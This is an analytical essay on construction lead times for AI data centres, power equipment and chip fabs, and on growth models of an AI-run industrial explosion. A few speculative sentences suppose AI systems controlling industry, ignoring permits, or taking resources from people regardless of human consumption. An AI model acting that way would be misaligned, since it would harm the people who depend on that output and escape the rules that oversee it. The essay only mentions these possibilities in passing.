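Even the power record is a poor measure of how fast the industry builds. It rises when a firm puts more of its chips in one place, and it would fall if the firm split the same chips between two towns, although the total would not change. Neither the power record nor the computing record measures how long a project takes. Fayetteville set the computing record in October 2025, two and a half years after land clearing began. A series of ever larger projects, each started a little later than the last, would keep setting records even if each took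 longer to build than the one before.

Colossus 2, the largest site, now has 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which is 8 per cent of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. The average site has about 160 megawatts. Changes in the combined total cannot be used as a growth rate, because Epoch keeps adding sites it had not covered before. Later estimates can also change which site held the record. In June Epoch credited Prometheus with the record in February and again in May 2026, but the October estimates on its page about the site put Prometheus behind New Carlisle on both dates.

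Chip sales measure the industry's growth more directly. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of another Epoch analysis, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. That is faster than optimists about the buildout expect an AI-run industrial base to grow. But this is growth in one product, and part of it came from better chips. The industry that makes it could also draw on a far larger economy for steel, copper, gas and labour. American shipyards similarly drew on existing steel during the Second World War.

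### What builders are waiting for

The most widespread shortage is of electric power. In Northern Virginia, the wait to connect a data centre to the grid grew from two years to as many as seven, Cleanview reports, and Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests. Many developers therefore decided to generate their own power. At least three of the seven sites in Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar programme that includes Abilene, will run on-site gas plants to avoid the queue, according to Epoch AI.

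This shifted the wait to the makers of generating equipment. By June 2026, lead times for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient type that supplies much of the American grid, had reached up to seven years, according to Cleanview. The three main manufacturers had lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s, and they chose to raise prices rather than expand much. Crusoe turned to smaller turbines derived from jet engines, buying 10 in December 2024 and 19 more the following June. Other developers did the same, and the wait for these smaller turbines grew too. The developer of a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, ordered more than 670 piston engines. Another site, in New Mexico, is to use 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which until then had mostly powered single businesses.

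Each substitute added supply, so the shortages were less rigid than a seven-year wait suggests. But the substitutes cost more, and each worked best for whoever thought of it first. A data centre without its chips usually costs 9 to 11 billion dollars per gigawatt. Crusoe's chief executive put the figure for his at 19.2 billion, including the gas plants. But Amazon reached a gigawatt first, at New Carlisle, using power from the grid.

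All large sites need transformers, however they get their power, and in 2025 American buyers of the largest ones were commonly waiting two years or more. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. Electricians are also scarce, and in the United States an apprenticeship takes four or five years.

Abilene shows how these limits affect a single builder who repeats the same design. Crusoe began building the first two buildings in September 2024, with thousands of people working around the clock, and announced a year later that they were operational. Cleanview calls this the fastest timeline it has measured. The next pair, begun in March 2025, was due in March 2026 and still not online in June. Epoch AI's estimates show a smaller difference between the pairs. The second building was not fully running until December 2025, 15 months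 after work began, and the next two were running by late May 2026, after about 14 months. Crusoe seems to have built both pairs at a similar pace but missed a schedule based on its record time.

The first two buildings could also use a 200-megawatt substation already on the site, built in 2022 and since expanded, which was enough for both. The remaining six needed a new one-gigawatt substation and the gas plant.

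Other delays came more from officials and public opinion than from factories. In March 2026 New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to the fuel-cell site, and a data centre in New Jersey was delayed because its engines lacked an air permit. An AI-run builder that ignored permits could avoid such delays, as xAI partly did in Memphis, but it would still have to wait for the turbines.

### Longer waits at larger scale

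Epoch AI has argued that the queues are likely to persist as spending grows, because each larger step in computing requires slower kinds of construction. They might instead end once suppliers expand.

| What an AI firm has to do | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
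| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing. Epoch applied this to OpenAI, which in mid-2025 had more than $15 billion worth of computing and was multiplying that by 2.2 each year. At that pace, OpenAI would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times moves the date to about 2035.

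Longer lead times alone do not slow growth much, because firms can order earlier. A firm that expects to need a power plant in three years can order it now, and if every firm orders early enough, capacity can keep growing at the old rate. At growth of 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Adding one year to each tenfold step would move the trillion-dollar date only to about 2032 or 2033. Epoch gets a later date because it assumes that the delays accumulate. It argues that investors will not commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once when returns are uncertain. Instead, they will fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next, so each step begins only after the previous one has been built and tested. This financial dependence between steps lengthens the schedule in the same way as a physical one.

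Epoch acknowledges several ways to shorten lead times. Investors might learn to predict returns without waiting, and owners can apply for permits before they have the money. A government could finance everything at once, and robots might speed up construction, though Epoch calls that speculative. Epoch cites Colossus 1 as proof that lead times can shrink, and allows that the increase in lead time per tenfold step could be half as large as it assumes.

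The builds finished since then neither confirm nor refute the argument. The sites that reached a gigawatt did so in about 1.5 to 2.5 years, within the range Epoch gave for very large data centres. The computing record was still doubling every seven months in mid-2026, but construction on those sites began between 2022 and early 2025, when power and turbines were easier to get. If longer waits for power and turbines are slowing the industry, the effect should appear in the capacity that opens in 2027 and 2028.

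If AI systems ran an industrial base and controlled the necessary resources, they would not have to show investors a profit before starting the next power plant, so they could order many steps ahead and avoid most of the accumulated delay. They would still face the lead times in the table until something made the work itself faster, and those lead times apply to one firm buying from existing suppliers.

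## Growth models that apply the fastest build times to every industry

If AI systems and robots did all the work, today's suppliers could expand along with their customers, and so could the factories that supply those suppliers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated in his 2026 series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* that such an economy could double in size about once a year. He used record construction speeds to argue that construction time would not prevent this.

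### From purchase records to a growth rate

The estimate starts from *input-output tables*, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Binder's article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) explains that the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed tables cover 2017. Binder combines them with figures for the machines and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

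An invented example shows how such data can be used to calculate a growth rate. Suppose a machine can either build one new machine a year or smelt enough steel for two. For the fastest growth, two of every three machines should build machines and the third should make their steel. Every three machines then produce two new ones a year, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.67 a year and doubles in about twelve and a half months. With any other split, there is either too little steel or too few machines to use it. John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum rate for any number of industries, and it is now called the *von Neumann growth rate*.

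With hundreds of industries, the calculation solves

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the output that industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment and buildings needed to grow at rate g. Nothing is left for consumers. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

Binder first treats labour as free and then adds the cost of replacing it. A 30,000-dollar humanoid robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour worth 30 dollars an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks. The robot's computing would cost even less, since he estimates that one 425,000-dollar server, including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers. He then adds higher mining and energy costs, construction lags and some consumption. The table gives his results for factories that run around the clock with normal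 stoppages, as in a wartime emergency, and for factories that never stop.

| Added at each step | Growth per year, emergency operation | Doubling time | Growth per year, no stoppages | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Higher mining and energy costs | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
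| Construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

Consumption slows growth much more than construction does. The cost of robots could also matter more than Binder's article suggests. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time under emergency operation from about 11 months to 18, whereas Binder writes that even an increase of that size would not affect growth significantly.

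### How construction lags enter

Build times matter more the faster an economy grows, because a half-built factory ties up steel and machines that could have been producing something elsewhere. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a two-year wait adds only about 10 per cent to the cost of the capital. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the rest of the economy grows almost fivefold in that time.

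Binder puts current best practice for building large industrial facilities at about six months, citing Tesla's Shanghai factory, "built in 168 days", as an example. He notes that most factories take one to two years, and thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut that to three to six months. However, the 168 working days were for the factory's power connection, and the factory itself took about ten months to reach trial production.

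He then halves the build time to get what he calls the effective lag. If a builder spends evenly over six months, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait, so the average wait is three months. The table applies this rule to his results for emergency operation, with an equipment lag of a little over a month and without the higher mining and energy costs.

| Build time for structures | Effective lag | Growth per year | Doubling time |
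|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.75 | 11.1 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 0.70 | 11.9 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.66 | 12.6 months |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.59 | 14.1 months |
| 4 years | 2 years | 0.48 | 17.3 months |

The mistake about Shanghai barely affects Binder's main conclusion. Correcting the Shanghai figure from six months to ten adds about two weeks to the doubling time, and replacing the record with an ordinary factory time of about two years adds a little over two months. The estimate of 0.59 in the earlier table does not depend on the record, because it uses a six-month lag for structures, which corresponds to a one-year build under the halving rule.

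The halving rule applies to time spent building, but not to time a finished facility sits idle, when all of its capital is unused. Some of Meta's tents may wait almost two years for power, which would make their effective lag about that long. A factory that opens at a fraction of its planned output also leaves part of its capital idle.

Long construction times could also matter more if the economy had to give up fossil fuels. Binder estimates growth of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, compared with 0.79 for today's energy mix. None of these figures includes construction lags, and the median reactor has taken six years to build. Even with spending spread steadily over those six years, the effective lag is three years for some of the economy's most important capital.

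### Why lags matter more when growth is fast

A simplified economy with a single kind of capital shows why lags matter so much more at high growth rates. Let each unit of capital produce *a* units of new capital a year, and let each new unit take L years to come into use. The capital that starts work today comes from output produced L years ago, so the stock K grows at the rate

dK/dt = a·K(t − L).

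If the stock grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of exp(−gL). Substituting this gives

g = a·exp(−gL).

Without a lag, g equals a. With a lag, g appears on both sides of the equation, because faster growth makes the economy of L years ago smaller relative to today's, so the same lag reduces growth more. The table gives doubling times for an effective lag of three months, which corresponds to a six-month build, and for an effective lag of two years.

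| Capital produced per unit of capital each year (*a*) | Doubling time, L = 3 months | Doubling time, L = 2 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1 years | 8.2 years | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10 months | 19.5 months | 1.9 |
| 4 | 4 months | 10 months | 2.8 |

Building at record speed would hardly change the doubling time at growth of about 10 per cent a year, which is fast by today's standards. But it cuts the doubling time almost in half at *a* = 1, and by almost two-thirds at *a* = 4. Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. Making capital four times as productive cuts the doubling time by 64 per cent when the lag is three months, but by only 47 per cent when it is two years.

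Binder's table shows a smaller effect than the row for *a* = 1 because he lengthens the lag only for structures, which make up about half of the capital in his fastest-growing economy. The other half, mainly equipment, still arrives quickly.

### The fastest benchmarks in every industry

In Part 3 of the series, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if it changed its production methods but used no new technology. He removes capital and services that exist only for people, such as offices and payroll departments. He also brings factories closer to the performance of the best-managed ones, makes equipment cheaper and shorter-lived, and uses more robot labour in place of costly machinery. In a separate calculation, he lets many industries use the cheapest methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. The old methods help because they needed more labour but less capital, and robots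 would make labour cheap.

Because these changes raise growth, he treats lags in more detail. He assigns each industry times for building its structures and equipment, making its goods and shipping them. For nineteen industries, including metals, chemicals and chip factories, he adds the time it takes to bring a new plant into full use. The fast scenario assumes robot crews working around the clock and extensive prefabrication. It removes all regulatory and administrative time and sets physical durations to the fastest demonstrated, but keeps some minimum times for physical processes such as concrete setting.

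| Activity | Time today | In the fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling an aircraft | 9 to 12 months | Fastest demonstrated time |
| Building a ship's hull | 12 months | Fastest demonstrated time |
| Making a power transformer | 3 months | Fastest demonstrated time |
| Bringing a heavy-industry plant into full use | Varies by industry | About a third of today's time |
| Processing an advanced chip wafer | 90 days | About a third of today's time |
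| Making aluminium or cement | 1 week | About a third of today's time |
| Growing crops | 60 days | A fifth shorter |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | Unchanged |

The scenario divides most production times by three across manufacturing, whether or not anyone has made that product so quickly, so not all of its times are records. It includes the time to make and ship components, so it can account for the work that prefabrication moves off site, but only if those times include that work.

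Giving each industry its own lags hardly changes the original result. Growth is 0.68 a year, compared with 0.66 in Part 1 for a six-month structure lag (Part 3 quotes the Part 1 figure as 0.63). The new production methods change growth much more, as the third column of the next table shows.

The one-sector equation gives a rough estimate of these results if structures took an ordinary two years to build. The fall from 0.79 without lags to 0.68 in the fast scenario corresponds to an average lag of about two and a half months for all capital. If structures took two years but equipment still arrived quickly, the average lag would be about six months. The last column shows the result of applying this longer lag to each case.

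| Production methods | Growth per year, fast scenario | Doubling time | Rough doubling time with two-year builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months | 14 months |
| Without capital and services for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months | 11 months |
| All four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months | 7.5 to 8 months |
| Cheapest methods since 1947, and three of the changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months | 6 to 6.5 months |

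Slower construction adds between one and a half and two months to the doubling time in every row of the table, which has a larger effect on the size of the economy at higher growth rates. With 2017 methods, three years of growth would make the economy almost eight times as large at the fast scenario's speeds and about six times as large with two-year builds. At the highest growth rate in the table, it would be about 250 times as large at the fast scenario's speeds and about 63 times as large with two-year builds. A forecast of doubling every four or five months therefore depends on the record build times, although growth could be much faster than today without them.

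The high growth rates are less certain than the first row. The upper figure in each range depends on estimates of how much cheaper each type of equipment could become, which the AI model Claude made component by component without empirical data. Binder considers the most reliable change to be removing offices and other facilities for people, which alone cuts the doubling time to nine or ten months.

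### When lags overlap and when they add up

All of these rates are for an economy that already has every industry in the right proportions. Existing steel mills can supply a new machine works while another mill is being built, and that mill's steel then goes into the next round of construction. Builders can work on mines, mills, machine works and power stations at the same time, so their lags overlap.

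If none of these industries existed yet, the lags would add up wherever builders needed one facility's output to construct the next. Five such facilities would take two and a half years at the record pace of six months each, and ten years at an ordinary pace of two years each. The ordinary pace quadruples the total here, while in Binder's steady economy it adds about two months to the doubling time. The halving rule doesn't apply, because the next builder has to wait for the facility to open even if its owner spent the money gradually. The wait is shorter if the facility can open partially and the next builder needs only a little steel or power at first.

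Today's economy is somewhere in between, with nearly all the industries that an automated economy would need, but in the wrong proportions. To reach the fastest growth, construction would have to rise from about 5 per cent of American output to almost 20 per cent, and machinery from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. There is also no large robot industry yet.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from one to the other. An imaginary planner decides how much each of 71 industries produces and invests while keeping consumption at or above today's level. The planner first builds up the industries that make machinery and materials. With emergency operation and no lags, machinery and metals double within months, but electricity and other utilities take 2.4 years to double because they start large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of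 the economy's size.

Lags slow growth much more during this period. With the highest reinvestment he considers, a half-year lag on all new capital lengthens the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to 4.1, and a one-year lag lengthens it to 5.6, an increase of more than three years. The one-sector equation suggests that the same one-year lag would add only about seven months to each doubling in steady growth.

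One of those three extra years arises because the model starts with no projects already under construction, so nothing new opens until the first investments have passed through the lag. A real economy would have some projects underway, though perhaps few of the right kind. The other two years seem to arise because the economy has to build in several rounds, with new machinery factories needed before it can build power stations on a large scale. Some of its lags therefore add up even though nearly every industry already exists.

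The half-year lag in this model is close to record speed. Binder bases it on about six months from ground-breaking to operation, with shorter times for equipment, and does not halve the build time here. If structures took two years, which is an ordinary build time, the average lag would be about a year. That would delay the first doubling by about a year and a half, from roughly four to five and a half years to roughly five and a half to seven, depending on how much of its output the economy reinvests.

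Growth speeds up after that. If the economy reinvests up to half of its output and the lag is half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. By then the economy is close to the ideal proportions, and most of the lags overlap.

In the model, reusing existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, because people still need most of what these facilities produce, and houses are of little use for making factories. Converting existing facilities helped American shipbuilders more during the Second World War, when the government was willing to cut civilian production. An AI system that did not care about human consumption could take more from the existing economy than the model's planner does.

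The planner is better coordinated than any real economy. It knows what every industry will need years ahead and never waits to see whether an investment pays off, whereas Epoch AI expects investors to wait. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This description is fair, because the calculation finds the fastest feasible path. But the model leaves out technological improvements and any automation before full AI control, both of which could make the transition faster.

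### Leaving out the queues

Part 3 leaves backlogs out of its lags. It allows about three months for a power transformer, the time needed to make one, and treats the years that buyers wait as "queue depth, not build time". *No end in sight*, from the consultancy RSM, puts lead times for transformers and switchgear at three to five years.

A model of steady growth, in which demand and factory capacity grow at the same rate, can correctly leave out the queue of orders. Buyers can order early, and a transformer that nobody has started making ties up no copper or steel, so the length of the queue has no direct effect on how many transformers the factory makes each year. But a queue that keeps getting longer means that capacity is growing too slowly, which cannot happen when every industry is already in the right proportion to the others.

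Factories do start the transition with too little capacity. Suppose transformer makers have orders equal to four years of current output and their capacity doubles every year. They would need almost two years to fill those orders, even with no new ones. A buyer who joined the queue today would wait that long for something that takes three months to make. The makers would also need time to build their first new factories before capacity could start doubling.

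The transition model includes some of this delay because no industry can produce more than its capacity allows. But with only 71 industries, it treats many different products as one. Spare capacity in a factory that makes farm machinery can appear to relieve a shortage of turbines, even though the factory would need different tools, which have their own waiting lists. The American shortage of valves and heat exchangers in 1942 would be hard to see in totals for the machinery industry.

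Assuming that today's lead times are permanent would instead overestimate future delays, because suppliers expand and buyers find substitutes. The three-month build time for a transformer is a reasonable long-run benchmark, but it doesn't help predict when the first extra power station will open.

### Other estimates and the limits of automation

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar doubling time. It assumes current physical technology but abundant AI for mental work, and tentatively estimates that the number of self-replicating robots could at first double "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Binder cites this estimate as agreeing with his own, but he thanks Davidson for comments, so the two estimates are not entirely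 independent.

Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage, not included in Binder's transition model, in which AI systems direct human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. If so, much of the new capacity could exist before robots took over, and the transition would be shorter. A tenfold increase would still need more power stations and machine tools, however well AI directed the workers.

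Forethought also says that industry would grow more slowly than AI software improves, partly because robots take longer to make more robots than AI systems take to improve AI. The note estimates that robot technology improves more slowly too, doubling in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to expect much slower growth. In their model, production consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the least productive tasks, which they call *weak links*, limit total output. Suppose there are twenty equally important tasks and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is one-half. Making nineteen of the tasks ten times as productive raises total output about sevenfold. Another tenfold improvement in the same nineteen multiplies output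 by only about 2.4, because the twentieth task has not improved.

They find evidence of this effect in American data. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) in the private business sector would have grown 87 per cent less up to 2023. Most of the growth came from machines taking over new tasks, and much less came from better machines for tasks that were already automated.

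Binder replies that people whose tasks are automated can move to the ones that remain. If one task in twenty still required humans, twenty times as many people could work on it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a little more than four doublings, and he expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. He also points out that many of the hardest tasks to automate, such as babysitting, are not needed to make machines.

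The two sides disagree less about weak links than it may seem. Binder's basic model allows even less substitution between materials than Jones and Tonetti's, since every industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions and a shortage of one stops production. His model grows fast because he assumes that machines can do all the work and that the economy can produce more of every input. Jones and Tonetti study the history of an economy where neither was true, and they cover services as well as industry.

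Binder's reply is convincing for tasks that most people could learn quickly. It is weaker for work that takes years of training, because a factory cannot train twenty times as many former shop assistants as specialists in the months it takes to double. Having twenty times as many workers available also doesn't relieve a shortage of a machine that only one company knows how to make.

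## The order in which chip factories and their suppliers must be built

Only the Dutch firm ASML knows how to make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The mirrors inside them come only from the German optics company Zeiss. According to ASML's annual report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026), Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. An AI-run economy would need advanced chips for its servers and probably for its robots. Making more chips requires more mirrors, then more machines, then a chip factory (a *fab*) to put them in, then a long period of trial production. Some of this work can overlap, but much of it has to happen in that order.

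### How long fabs take

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that about 635 new fabs built around the world between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. Permits for a larger fab can take another 12 to 18 months, according to a finding by American presidential advisers cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

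Japan built fabs fastest, in an average of 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. The Americas averaged 736. The average for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, even though the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. In China, the average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs rose from 75 to 95.

China's figures suggest that a country can build more fabs and build them faster. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because VerWey counted only fabs that were producing by December 2020, which leaves out slow projects begun late in the decade. Foreign firms such as Samsung and TSMC also ran most of China's large advanced fabs, so part of the skill came from abroad. Even Chinese fabs with a monthly capacity of at least 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) took 655 days on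 average, less than the average for all Chinese fabs.

VerWey does not give the fastest times. TrendForce (2025) reports that an executive at Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, described a large fab in Taiwan that took about 19 months to construct and said that building in the United States takes twice as long. The Japanese average was also 19 months, so some fabs must have gone up faster. But the Taiwanese fab was built only about 15 per cent faster than the world average, whereas Colossus went up three to six times faster than usual.

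Two recent fabs built by TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, were ready for equipment after roughly 20 months, but reaching volume production took about another year at Kumamoto in Japan and another two years in Arizona. TSMC began building at Kumamoto in April 2022, opened the plant in February 2024 and started volume production that December. In Arizona it began building in April 2021, moved in the first machines in December 2022 and reached volume production in late 2024.

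Part of the difference is that Kumamoto makes older types of chip, without EUV machines. TSMC also blamed the one-year delay in Arizona on a shortage of workers experienced in installing such equipment. Tom's Hardware's *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world* lists the same delay, along with one at a Samsung plant in Texas that was late because the company had not received its government subsidy.

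### ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors

In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines, which it calls low-NA, at around 65 for the year. It planned to add 30 per cent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). By October ASML no longer expected its planned supply for either year to fully meet demand, according to its chief executive (RTTNews, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026).

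Plans like these can change a lot. In 2021 ASML expected its EUV shipments to double between 2020 and 2025, but they rose from 31 to 44, excluding a newer type called High-NA. The machines also improved over that period, and a model due in early 2027 should process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. If every machine shipped in 2027 were that model, the new printing capacity delivered that year would rise by up to 47 per cent instead of 30. Upgrading machines already in fabs adds more capacity without new construction.

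Customers wait more than a year for an EUV machine, although until recently ASML took only about 22 weeks to build and test one. ASML is trying to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, partly by testing less and by converting clean-room space from research to production, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of ASML's July earnings call, reports that the planned production increases need no new clean rooms.

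Zeiss is harder to speed up. It broke ground on an extension of its main site at Oberkochen in May 2022 and moved into the first new building fifty months later, in July 2026. According to ZEISS (2026), that building holds offices, and the others will open in stages. Fifty months is about twice as long as listed companies usually take to build a new plant, though Zeiss may have seen little reason to hurry before the AI boom. It continued to make mirrors in its existing halls during construction.

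The mirrors take months to make. Each mirror for the High-NA machines weighs several hundred kilograms, and Zeiss has to measure its surface several times during production in a vacuum chamber ten metres long. More floor space lets Zeiss work on more mirrors at once, but each still takes as long to make. In *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, van Gerven (2026) notes that Zeiss has delayed EUV production in the past, although one of its executives now says it can expand further if necessary.

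ASML helps pay for that expansion. At the end of 2025 it had lent Zeiss's chip-equipment business 1.91 billion euros and paid another 1.19 billion in advance for optics. ASML, whose order books are full, is financing its supplier early, whereas Epoch AI expects investors to wait for one step to pay off before funding the next.

### Adding up the chain

The table lists the stages for one additional line of advanced chips. The six months for Zeiss's mirrors is an assumption, because Zeiss does not give an exact time. The times for installation and trial production come from a Samsung engineer, whose argument about AI appears below, and they agree well with what happened in Arizona.

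| Stage | Typical time | Fastest documented time | What must exist first | What can overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New optics factory | At least 50 months | No faster optics case; 10 months for Tesla's Shanghai car factory | A site, measuring chambers, trained staff | Mirror-making in existing halls |
| Set of mirrors | 6 months (assumed) | Same | Space in an optics factory | Other sets of mirrors; other machine parts |
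| EUV machine | 5 months | 3½ months (ASML's target) | Mirrors and thousands of other parts | Construction of the fab |
| Fab building | 20 months | 19 months | Permits, power, water | Construction of the machines |
| Installing the machines | 3 to 4 months | 12 months including trial production (Kumamoto) | A finished clean room | Work on later parts of the fab |
| Trial production | 12 to 24 months | Included above | A complete line of machines | Learning at other fabs with the same process |
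| First full production run | 3 months | Same | A process that works | Assembly of servers and robots up to the point where they need chips |

How long the chain takes depends on whether Zeiss can make the extra mirrors in its existing factories. If it can, the fab's owner can order machines when construction starts, and they typically arrive after about 15 months, before the building is ready. The building takes 20 months, installation 4, trial production about 18 and the first full run 3, for a total of 45 months. Without the full run, the total is 42 months, about what TSMC took in Arizona. If Zeiss first has to build a new factory, the mirrors and machines take 61 months, and the fab building is finished long before they arrive.

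| Assumption | Zeiss has room | Zeiss needs a new factory |
|---|---|---|
| Typical times throughout | 45 months | 86 months |
| Typical times, but the fab building takes 10 months | 40 months | 86 months |
| Fastest times documented in the chip industry | 34 months | 75 months |
| The same, with an optics factory built in 10 months | 34 months | 35 months |

Putting up a fab building as fast as Tesla built its Shanghai factory would cut construction by ten months but the whole project by only five, because the building would stand empty until the machines arrived. By July 2026, the machines for 2027 were already nearly sold out, so a new customer would save even less. If Zeiss has to expand first, a faster fab building saves no time overall.

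Record speed would help far more at the optics factory, where it would save 40 months. But nobody has built such a factory in ten months, and the comparison with a car plant leaves out the time needed to make the measuring chambers and train the staff. The other fast times are also optimistic, because Kumamoto's year of installation and trials was for an older process and ASML's shorter assembly time is still a goal.

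The totals in both tables assume that each stage is a single job that finishes on time. Merge bias, the extra delay when work must wait for the last of several parallel jobs, would lengthen all of these totals. It would probably lengthen the total for the machines most, since the optics of a High-NA machine alone contain more than 65,000 parts.

### Waiting, processing and trial production

Much of the time in this sequence is spent waiting. An EUV machine arrives a year or more after it is ordered, and assembly and testing take less than half of that time. The rest is spent waiting in the queue and making components. Builders also wait for permits, and Arizona's extra year was spent waiting to the extent that a shortage of experienced installers caused it. Enough capacity, labour and official goodwill could remove most of these delays. An AI-run builder might provide the labour, but the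 capacity would take years to build.

Polishing a mirror, processing a wafer and curing concrete all take time however many workers are available. Concrete, for example, often needs about a month to reach full strength. But some of these times can be shortened. ASML found that some of the testing in the 22 weeks was precautionary and could be left out. A wafer's three months include time spent queuing for machines, and fabs can move urgent batches ahead. As with the A-1 ratings in wartime America, this works only while most batches are not urgent.

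During trial production, engineers mostly learn how to raise a new fab's *yield*, the share of its chips that work, which is usually too low at first. They run wafers through thousands of steps, look for the causes of defects, change the settings and try again. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only once a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. Simulations do not yet predict these effects well enough to replace the trials.

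Suppose each round of trials takes three months to process the wafers and one month to study them, and the fab needs six rounds. That makes 24 months. An AI system that studied the results instantly would cut this to 18. If it also learned twice as much from each round and needed only three, the total would fall to 9. The larger gain comes from needing fewer rounds, and nobody knows how many a much better engineer would need. (Fabs test many changes at once, so only changes that depend on earlier results have to wait for the next round.)

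Fabs can also learn from each other, as the Liberty yards did. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that early yields in Arizona were about four percentage points above those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. By then TSMC had been using the process in Taiwan for about two years. A fab that copies a working process can skip much of the trial and error, but a chipmaker that moves to a new process every two years has to go through it again each time.

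### Would AI speed up chip production?

The Samsung engineer, who develops AI systems for a fab in the United States, thinks AI would help only a little, even if it did all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that this would raise the growth rate of chip production by 20 to 30 per cent over the next two to three years, with or without humanoid robots. Capacity for advanced chips would grow by about 17 or 18 per cent a year instead of 14, and capacity for all chips by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent instead of 7.

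On these figures, advanced capacity would double in a little over four years instead of just over five. After three years, it would be about 8 to 11 per cent larger than without the AI, a far smaller effect than "20 to 30 per cent" might suggest.

The reasons are mostly ASML's machines, the physical trials and the time that materials need, as described earlier. The engineer argues that robots would add little because the machines in an advanced fab already move and process wafers automatically, and people mainly do repairs. New technicians can learn the simpler jobs in 8 to 10 weeks.

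The engineer is 70 to 80 per cent confident about which bottlenecks AI could address, but is much less sure what such AI could do and calls the growth estimate a guess based on experience. The engineer also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. ASML's statement shows that the yearly figure is right. The quarterly figure may come from confusing EUV machines with all lithography machines, since ASML sold 67 new lithography machines in the first quarter of 2026. The error overstates EUV output fourfold and so understates the bottleneck, which means that correcting it helps the engineer's case.

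ASML's plans are a bigger problem for the estimate, because the company intends to raise EUV output by 30 per cent in a year without any such AI. If its shipments kept growing at that rate, the number of machines in use would eventually also grow by 30 per cent a year, well above the 18 per cent the engineer expects with AI. Other equipment could still limit production, but the baseline of 14 per cent looks too low for a period when chipmakers are this eager to expand.

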